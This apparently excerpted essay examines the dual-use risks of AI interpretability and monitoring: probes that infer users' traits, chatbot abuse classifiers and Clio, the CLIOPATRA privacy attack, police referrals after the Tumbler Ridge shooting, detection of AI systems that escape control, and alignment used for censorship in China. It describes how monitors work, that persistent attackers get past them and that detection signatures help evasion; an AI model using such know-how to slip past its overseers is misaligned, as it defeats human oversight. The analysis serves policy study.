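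The study is better evidence of what users gain. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. People could not have found these biases so easily without a way to see and change the model's estimate of them. Seven participants worried about privacy, but one preferred to see and correct the chatbot's picture of her rather than have it stay hidden.

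### What the accuracy figures measure

The probes scored high on the imaginary users because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written those users to reveal their traits, so any competent classifier could find the clues. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of short strings of letters and words. It scored 92% to 98%, and all of the dashboard's display probes fell within its margin of error.

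Garg proposes judging a probe by how much it adds to such a baseline:

share of the gap closed = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from the wording alone, and the ceiling is the best possible score. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes close most of the gap between them. Garg trained a word-count classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where it scored 49%, no better than guessing. The probes scored 97%, which closes (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the gap. For the dashboard, the floor is already close to the ceiling, so the scores can't show whether the model represents its user.

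The steering experiment is separate and stronger evidence. Changing the model's activations changed its answers, so its behaviour depends on something like a user model. But someone who only wants to profile people doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information, and for these chats a word count would have worked as well as a probe.

A 2026 replication shows which words the probes respond to. It used a smaller Llama model and 520 pairs of messages, made by changing one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages. A neutral message scored 0.94 for "male". Adding "As a dad of three" raised the score to 0.996, while "as a mum of three" lowered it to about 0.5. The probe responded equally strongly to both phrases. Before the sigmoid, "dad" added about 2.75 to the score and "mum" subtracted about 2.75. The neutral message started at about 2.75, so "mum" brought it to about zero, which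 the sigmoid converts to 0.5.

Adding a single emoji flipped the gender estimate in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the estimated socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. British spelling had almost no effect. The pattern was much the same in three other models. If an agency ran these probes on short messages, its results would depend partly on emojis, which people who have read about the effect can leave out.

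### The same reading, for the user or for a watcher

The software could send the same four estimates to the user's screen, to an advertiser or to a police database. Weaver quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot that uses a friendly conversation to work out how much the buyer is ready to spend. At a 2025 workshop on the dashboard, some participants worried that malicious actors could use such dashboards to harm people. Others pointed out that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. Their proposals included testing on real conversations and letting users see the traits that companies infer about them.

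A company can also read personal traits from a model's activations to make its chatbot fairer. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how recommendations change when a user mentions Kwanzaa or writes "no cap". The method measures the shift in activations that accompanies this change, then uses the shift's average direction to suppress the change. The company must therefore be able to detect the demographic signal it wants to remove.

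Profiling with probes takes little compute only for those with access to the chatbot's servers. Anyone who has only the text could instead give it to a language model and ask who wrote it.

### Asking a model to guess

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, using conversations by real people who had reported their own traits. They gave Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, 8,011 conversations and asked it to guess seven traits of each user. It answered for 7,481 and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. The scores below are roughly the percentage of correct guesses. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common group.

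| Trait | Kimi's guesses | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi beat the simple rule on only two traits. Probes on two smaller models generally did only slightly better than guessing. When a probe had to choose between two equally common groups, its best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false ones, was around 70 out of 100. The researchers used different models and measures for the two approaches, so the results don't show which is better. Probes do much better on invented users. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), they reached 100% on scripted introductions in which users stated or hinted at their traits.

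A single conversation may contain too little information about the user. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their own demographics, then asked Llama 3.3 to guess age bracket, gender and country from the rest. Its F1 scores (here from 0 to 1) were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, all above simpler baselines.

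The errors followed stereotypes. Technical questions led the model to classify the user as a man, and fluent English led it to classify the user as American. It misclassified half of the women and roughly half of the Pakistani users, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Based on the reported rates, it classified gender correctly for about 76% of users, compared with 66% if it had always answered "man".

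Most governments already record their citizens' age, gender and nationality. They are less likely to record political views, which proved hard to infer. The model predicted voting preference for 212 of the Indian users from their ChatGPT logs with an F1 of 0.52, and its predictions from their Google or YouTube histories were worse. Religion was easier to predict from YouTube searches (0.83) than from chats (0.71), so an agency looking for members of a faith might do better with older kinds of data. Forum posts may reveal more about politics, since people write them partly to express opinions. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that language models can reliably identify political alignment from such posts, even when the discussion is not about politics.

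Zaman and Garimella used a free open-weight model and ordinary written instructions. A state with the logs could do the same without knowing anything about probes, so withholding the dashboard paper would have protected hardly anyone from this kind of profiling. The paper may help a chatbot company profile its users more cheaply, but the company's engineers could train a logistic regression without it.

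### Personality, and what users think of being read

Knowing someone's personality might be more useful for propaganda than knowing their age. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, who also took a standard test of the "Big Five" traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels of each trait, rather than using a probe or asking a chatbot.

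*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews report, puts the best accuracy in predicting personality traits at 61%. Agreeableness and emotional stability were easier to predict than conscientiousness, and longer chat histories improved accuracy. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline. This is a relative gain, so a baseline of 40%, for example, would rise to about 58%.

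Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, asked three general-purpose models to infer the same five traits from 555 interviews, without training them for the task. They stressed how limited the models were. A chatbot has an advantage over software that reads old logs because it can ask questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compares different instructions to the chatbot, including one to draw out information relevant to personality.

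An accuracy of 61% would be a poor basis for an arrest, but it could be enough for a campaign of tailored messages, where a wrong guess only wastes a message. According to Desmarais, Cögendez and colleagues similarly consider the risk to any one person quite small but see "major risks at large scale", such as political manipulation.

People are often less alarmed than one might expect by what a model infers from their chats. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes inferences about a person from their ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They considered 77% accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Several thought the tool would help them learn about themselves.

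Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.7. One participant was disturbed that the system could infer from her writing that she might be socially isolated.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the chatbot company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside software that acts on a user's behalf. The researchers did not ask about governments, but one participant called an inference about legal records and gender identity a violation "especially in the current political climate". People who volunteer their chat histories for a study are probably more relaxed about privacy than most, so these figures may understate the objections. Participants also seem to distinguish between seeing their own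 profile and having it given to someone else.

### From activations to brain scans

Some people who worry about AI safety conjecture that mature interpretability methods would also work on human brains with moderate adjustment. A theory that explained how a large artificial network stores beliefs and intentions might help explain how the brain, another large network, stores them. A government could then read a person's thoughts without waiting for them to write anything down.

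Neuroscientists used linear classifiers on brain activity before AI researchers used them on language models, so part of the transfer has already happened in the opposite direction. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong, in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, trained linear classifiers on scans of the visual cortex and could tell which way the stripes a volunteer was looking at were tilted. Garg describes the probes used on AI models as analogous to these older methods, and applies the same test of what a probe adds to both. A laboratory that already decodes brain scans would learn little from another paper on linear probes.

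Recording the brain is harder. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues had three volunteers each listen to 16 hours of stories in a functional MRI scanner. These scanners track blood flow, which changes too slowly to capture individual words. Their system therefore used a language model to propose phrases, predicted the scan each phrase would produce, and kept the phrases whose predicted scans best matched the actual one. It produced a loose paraphrase that captured the meaning about half the time.

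A decoder trained on one volunteer barely worked on another. Volunteers could also defeat it by doing arithmetic or silently telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Tang and Huth reduced the scanning needed for a new person to about an hour by using data from people already scanned at length. The new person still had to lie motionless and pay attention.

Magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, is much faster than MRI but requires a shielded room. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy and colleagues at Meta recorded 35 volunteers typing sentences they had just memorised, some with this method and some with electrodes on the scalp. A decoder that reconstructed the sentences from magnetoencephalography recordings got 32% of characters wrong on average and 19% wrong for the best participants. It could draw on signals from finger movements, which a suspect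 who was not typing would not produce.

Implants do far better. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Card and colleagues placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system identified 97.5% of the words he was trying to say. It reached about 90% accuracy after less than two hours of training.

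In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz and colleagues used similar implants to decode imagined speech with up to 74% accuracy. They could sometimes detect numbers as participants counted silently, even though they had not told participants to count in words. As a safeguard, they tested a decoder that stays locked until the user imagines a password.

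All the participants in these experiments cooperated, and the most accurate systems required brain surgery. None of the experiments recovered an opinion that someone was trying to hide. The decoders benefited from AI, but mainly from ordinary language models, which predict likely words and were not developed as interpretability tools.

### Sparse autoencoders on brain data

A better test of the conjecture is whether newer interpretability tools work on brains. A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, looks for recurring patterns without labels. It turns a list of activations x into a new list z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

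z = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Cz

A and C are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises using many entries of z at once, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The network therefore learns to describe each x with a few active entries. Researchers look at what activates each entry and try to give it a name, such as "faces" or "legal language".

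*BrainExplore* (2025) applies this method to functional MRI data, where x is a pattern of brain activity, to find visual concepts in the human brain. Real scans are scarce and noisy. The researchers had about 10,000, so they added about 120,000 artificial ones from a model that predicts the scan an image would produce. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and artificial scans, but the patterns found may still partly reflect the model that made the predictions.

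*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Other researchers had trained this transformer on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The autoencoder finds patterns in the transformer's activations, rather than in the recordings themselves. The paper also notes that neuroscientists were the first to use sparse autoencoders, over two decades ago.

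These projects show that tools popular in AI interpretability can help scientists look for structure in brain data. Both projects deal with vision, and neither tries to read a person's beliefs or loyalties. The idea that such tools could do so remains a conjecture.

Progress in interpreting language models may also not carry over smoothly to brains, which are harder to measure and experiment on. Researchers can record every activation in a language model exactly, run the same text again, and change one number to see the effect. A brain scan gives them an imprecise record of only some of the brain's activity, and they can't return the brain to an earlier state to repeat the test. Better interpretability methods might extract more from a scan, but they can't recover information the scanner didn't record.

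The 2026 post *Telepathy is algorithmically easy* is more optimistic about the software. It argues that people could learn to exchange translated brain activity by talking to each other while they practise. But it also gives about a 45% chance to a set of outcomes in most of which telepathy fails entirely. The method requires two willing people to train together, so it is a poor model for an interrogation.

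The company Conduit is already gathering data for this kind of technology. According to Decker's *No we should not develop telepathy*, it invites people to an office in San Francisco to talk with an AI while a device records their brain activity from outside the skull. Decker doubts the signals are clean enough for the technology to work well, but thinks that if it did, it would be "the greatest aid of totalitarianism ever invented". A dictator who could detect the first signs of doubt could act before the doubters found one another.

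Supporters of mind-reading reply that voters could use it to test whether politicians mean what they promise. Officials seem unlikely to face such a test on equal terms, because a head of government could refuse it by citing state secrets, while a junior official who refused could lose their job.

Publishing a large collection of brain recordings matched to words is more likely to speed up brain reading than publishing a paper on probes or sparse autoencoders. Tang and Huth needed only an hour with a new person because others had already spent many hours in the scanner. Releasing such a collection could save a state some of that scanning, though the state would still need a suitable scanner and a person who lies still and pays attention.

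## Monitoring of chatbot conversations

Brain decoders still need a cooperative volunteer in a scanner, whereas chatbot users type in their plans, worries and medical symptoms of their own accord. Chatbot companies monitor these conversations to stop people from using chatbots for cyberattacks or violence, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported some users to the police.

### From a score to a police report

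The first check is automatic and must use little computation because it covers every exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used language models for this check, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version that combines a linear probe with a small language model. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination could resist attacks better than the small model alone, with about a hundredth of the computation.

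The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built by the company Reflection AI, scores every token of the user's request and the chatbot's reply. It keeps a running record of the conversation, so each score also depends on earlier messages. The score should rise when a user asks for help with an attack, fall when the chatbot refuses, and rise again if the chatbot later helps. When set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

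Reflection AI's method for making training data may be more useful to a state than the design of its probe. The company needed over a million labelled passages. It got some conversations from suppliers and generated others by having an AI system play the attacker. A language model then labelled each passage by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's policy on cyber misuse. A censor could replace those questions with ones about a banned party to produce training data without collecting conversations from real dissidents first. The resulting probe might do badly on real people, as the dashboard's probes did after training on imaginary users.

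Next, as in the Gemini cascade, a larger model checks the exchanges that the first stage can't settle. This costs about a fiftieth as much as running the larger model on everything. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who keep adapting their requests until one gets through, so such a monitor is better at catching careless users than determined ones.

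At the third stage, company staff review conversations, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the total. Anthropic set the thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers++* so that the system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Reviewers decide whether a user broke the rules, and the company may then restrict or ban the account. The company also tells the police if the case seems dangerous enough.

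By then the company has done much of an investigator's work. It has searched millions of conversations, picked out one, and matched it to an account. A police force could not do this without access to the conversations.

### Finding patterns with Clio

A classifier looks for kinds of misuse its designers anticipated. Anthropic built another tool, Clio, to discover uses nobody had thought to look for. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, a small language model first summarises each conversation, for example as a request for help with a character in a Minecraft mod. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A larger model then gives each group a title and a short description, and sorts the groups into broader categories. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices.

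An analyst studying general usage sees the groups rather than the conversations. Clio has four safeguards to keep private information out of what the analyst sees:

1. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes a group also has instructions to leave out private details.
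4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

"Private" covers small organisations as well as individuals, so a description that pointed to a village of 100 people would fail the last check. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They also tested the groups' accuracy on invented chats whose topics they had chosen.

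| Test of accuracy | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries that reviewers judged accurate, out of 200 | 96% |
| Topics recovered from 19,476 invented chats on ordinary subjects | 94% |
| Topics recovered from 19,488 invented chats on harmful subjects | 84% |

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results back to individual accounts. In one case this exposed a network of automated accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

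Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select a sample of conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation. Clio grouped them, and staff checked the groups for signs of harm and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related removals were for ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

A company is entitled to keep campaigners off its product. However, the same method would work just as well for a government looking for the organisers of an opposition movement, with the list of accounts going to a ministry instead of a safety team. Users' protection depends on settings and staff rules, which the company can change or a government with enough power over it can force it to change.

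Clio can also protect users from mistakes by other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared its groups with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with a CV, asked security-related programming questions, or discussed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Clio's groups do not trigger automatic bans, because they can include innocent users.

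### Testing the privacy claims

The audit of 5,000 conversations did not test deliberate attacks on the safeguards. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested such attacks on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted histories were almost always correct. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

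Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and described the fixes it was exploring. In August 2026 the company presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. An outside audit for the pilot failed to identify any user. Annamalai's group replies that the auditors didn't consider an attacker with the abilities and motives the group had tested, and that wider access makes such an attacker more likely.

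Annamalai and colleagues chose Clio because it was the only well-documented system of its kind that made strong privacy claims. Other companies run similar tools but have not published the details needed to repeat the test, such as the instructions they give their models. Anthropic has therefore received criticism that its more secretive competitors have avoided, although nothing suggests that their systems are safer. The attack would be of little use to a state that can order a company to hand over its logs.

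### Why Anthropic published Clio

Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for publishing. The public needs to know how people use AI, which tests before release can't fully predict. The basic techniques were already widespread, and other researchers had released similar tools for grouping and summarising text in the previous year. They also wanted to be open with users about the system.

"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" acknowledges that a tool like Clio could be misused in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties. To reduce this risk, Anthropic restricts who can use Clio, collects as little data as possible, limits how long it keeps the data, and leaves out any analysis by geography. The privacy and civil-liberties experts Anthropic consulted also raised the question of government access to data.

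These precautions restrain Anthropic but not others who build their own version. For that risk, the stronger argument for publishing is that the techniques were not new. A security service without chat logs would gain almost nothing from the paper. A service that already has logs and a language model could work out on its own how to summarise and group the logs, though the paper would save it some trial and error, and the published cost and accuracy figures might help persuade a sceptical official to pay for the system.

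But the public learned a good deal from the paper. Without it, few Claude users would have known that a safety run can trace a pattern of conversations back to their accounts, and Annamalai and colleagues could not have tested the safeguards. Withholding it would not have stopped Anthropic's own monitoring. It seems clear that publishing was the better choice.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) calls the attack Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost four decades. A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (Vancouver Sun,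 2026) that OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

Some staff had wanted to act sooner. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI debated internally whether to alert the Canadian authorities. The law firm Edelson, a critic of the company, adds in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that the leadership decided not to report it. OpenAI's rule for reporting users at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also argued that reporting users too readily could distress a young person if police arrived unannounced.

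OpenAI set out looser referral rules in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its head of global policy, O'Leary (2026). Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under these rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. It had discovered the shooter's second account only after the police released the shooter's name.

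The case for reporting the user is easy to see. OpenAI had evidence the police did not have, its staff were worried enough to ban the user, and the ban did nothing to protect people in the town. A police visit might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given someone a chance to ask about weapons and offer help.

But this account stands out in hindsight from all the others that OpenAI banned for violent content. O'Leary does not say how many there were, so outsiders can't judge how many people who would never have hurt anyone would also meet the looser criteria. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the dilemma as how to protect the public while preserving people's privacy from both companies and governments. Someone who confides a violent fantasy to a chatbot may be trying to make sense of it, and may stop talking if the conversation could lead to a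 police visit.

OpenAI has since become much more willing to report people, or at least more open about doing so. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company didn't break down the figure. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that there is no earlier figure to compare it with, although OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027. Those reports can show how often reviewers were wrong only if they include what the police found as well as the number of referrals.

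The company is also adding measures that don't involve the police. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, and it will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on hurting people. These measures do less harm when the monitor is wrong, so it makes sense to use them on weaker evidence than would be needed to report someone to the police.

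### A joke and a diary

It is hard to judge a threat from text. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Claude user who, in August 2026, said he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police. He told a reporter that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

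In the other case, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's automatic monitoring picked up the messages, and a human team reviewed them because they were so severe and then alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and she faces a felony charge for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. The sheriff warned users that "you are never truly anonymous" and said that the woman described using AI like a "diary".

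Anthropic is hard to blame for reporting either message, since both users mentioned a gun and a specific target, and a reviewer cannot reliably tell a plan from a joke or a diary entry. Still, the woman was writing to software, and there is no indication that she sent the threat to anyone at the sheriff's office. Many people treat a chatbot as a private place to think, so a felony charge over a message like hers is harsh.

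Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Brinsa doesn't object to the two reports, but complains that Anthropic hasn't publicly explained who decides, how quickly, what threshold they use, or what happens to conversations that don't meet it.

Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports that Anthropic filed in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five of them involved threats in Claude conversations, and the company gave the police identifying information even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. This is a single local report, but if it is accurate, Anthropic has not always required a threat to be credible before giving a user's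 information to the police.

Companies have good reason to keep the exact settings of their classifiers secret, because people planning violence could use them to avoid detection. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for reviewers or the outcomes of past referrals. A would-be attacker gains little from learning that a company requires two reviewers to agree, or that a third of its referrals led to charges. Users could use this information to judge whether the monitoring justifies their loss of privacy.

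### Duties to report

OpenAI and Anthropic made these reports about violence voluntarily. O'Leary refers throughout to the company's own protocol and cites no law that obliged it to tell the police. US federal law does require online services that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, but it does not require them to search for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced the release of a tool for detecting such material and support for police investigators. Software that looks for a defined type of illegal content has a much narrower task than a reviewer who must guess whether someone will act on a threat.

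New laws may change what companies do about violence, even if the laws do not mention reporting. Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, lists seven categories of harm. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots against six of them, and in 145 of its 420 attacks (35%) a chatbot produced harmful content in full. That result supports stricter rules on what chatbots produce, but it is not evidence about whether companies should report their users.

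Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside supervision for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Such liability could have a similar effect to a duty to report users. A company could face ruinous costs for failing to report a user who later kills someone, but would probably face none for reporting a harmless user keeping a diary, so its lawyers would advise it to report more people.

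A broad legal duty to report conversations would help state surveillance more than any paper on probes. The police would regularly receive conversations that they could not otherwise see, already flagged as suspicious. The government could then obtain more kinds of conversation by adding a category to the law, without building or understanding a monitor itself.

### Monitoring AI systems from outside

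Some monitoring research is about AI systems rather than their users, but it raises a similar question about what to publish. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders could use open sources to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It suggests, for example, collecting conversations users have posted online and watching for unexpected network connections.

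They worry that a detailed description of the signs that reveal such a system would also help people, or eventually AI systems, avoid detection. But keeping everything secret would make it harder for academics, civil society groups and individual volunteers to take part in the monitoring, as they want them to. They see "no clean solution", and compromise by publishing the general framework, including a table of 12 signs, while reserving the more detailed signatures for restricted groups of practitioners.

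This is a reasonable compromise for preventing evasion, since a detection signature loses its value once the target knows it. It would be less effective against state surveillance, because a security service could well be among the trusted practitioners, while the people it watches would not be. Bollinger and colleagues discuss the risk that spies could steal what a monitoring body collects, but in their section on dual use they do not consider a government that uses the same methods on its citizens.

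## What states already do with alignment methods and language models

At least one government, China's, already relies on alignment methods to control what its citizens can find out. It requires companies to train their chatbots to refuse forbidden questions, using the same techniques that stop Western chatbots from explaining how to make a bomb. Ball and Hackemann use China as their main example in arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit".

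Neither the usual definition of alignment nor its techniques specify whose intentions and values an AI system should follow. A government or a system's owner can therefore use the techniques for censorship, which withholds information, or for manipulation, which distorts it.

All alignment suppresses or changes some answers, and societies disagree about where free speech ends, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. They count a use of alignment methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. Governments typically don't develop leading models themselves, but they can order companies to change theirs, and a company's owner can make such changes directly.

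A censor can intervene before a model is trained, during its later training, or while people are using it. Ball and Hackemann compare what each intervention requires and how deep its effect goes.

| | Filtering the training data | Training on preferences or rules | Controls at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The original training process | The trained parameters | The running service |
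| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Changing it later | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

### Filtering the training data

Before they train a model, developers remove duplicates, personal details and pornography from the text they collect. Some filters just count "dirty words" on a page, and others use a trained classifier. A censor can use the same tools. A keyword list is enough to remove text about a named event, while a classifier can also remove text about an idea that people express in many different words.

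A model can't repeat information that was filtered out of its training data unless later training or the user supplies it. Filtering is therefore the most thorough form of control, but also the most expensive, because a censor who wants to remove something else has to train the model again.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times account of Chinese engineers who filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of banned keywords. In 2023, the Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training.

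In 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China made filtering a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, which took effect that November. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then filter everything it keeps, for example with keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

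Some of this censorship also affects foreign models. Several studies that Ball and Hackemann cite found that Western chatbots censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese, apparently because the government has shaped so much of the Chinese text available for training. Their developers did not intend this. The problem is serious, but it comes mostly from decades of ordinary internet censorship, so we can learn little from it about what alignment research adds.

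### Training on preferences and rules

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to behave like an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. If people usually prefer answer A to answer B, training pushes r(A) above r(B). The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Answers score higher when they have the qualities that the people comparing them prefer, whether that is politeness or praise for the ruling party. A censor can therefore change what the chatbot says by selecting and briefing those people, without changing the formula or the code.

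Newer methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, make this easier because they train a model on written principles and need fewer human comparisons. A company can change what the model is meant to do by editing the principles and repeating the training. In May 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, revealed plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including President Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy.

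China's 2023 rules for generative AI require output to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or incites people to overturn the socialist system. To prove that they comply, companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether the model gives safe answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). They must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

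These figures come from unnamed "people familiar with the matter", so they are less certain than the published rules. The Wall Street Journal has since described a different test, as Keegan recounts in *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance*. A model is asked 2,000 questions, which the authorities update often, and must refuse 95% of those on forbidden topics. The two accounts could both be right if companies prepare the larger set of questions and are tested on the smaller one, but the requirements may also have changed.

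The procedure in the national standard closely follows ordinary alignment work. The standard suggests that companies build a bank of test questions, use it to improve the model, test again after each update, and do "safety fine-tuning" on labelled examples. At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The organisations that drafted the standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The English translation's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard.

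Alignment methods help a state censor a chatbot while keeping it useful. The standard requires a chatbot to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, but to answer everything else. A keyword filter struggles with this, since a block on "Tiananmen" would also stop a tourist from asking when the square opens. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn to answer the tourist's question but refuse a historian's question about the 1989 protests.

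Euronews (2026) describes an outside study in the journal PNAS Nexus that put more than 100 questions about state politics to Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and to models from elsewhere. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to give inaccurate answers. The researchers treated both as possible censorship. Refusals are the clearer sign of censorship, because a weak model can also get facts wrong without being censored.

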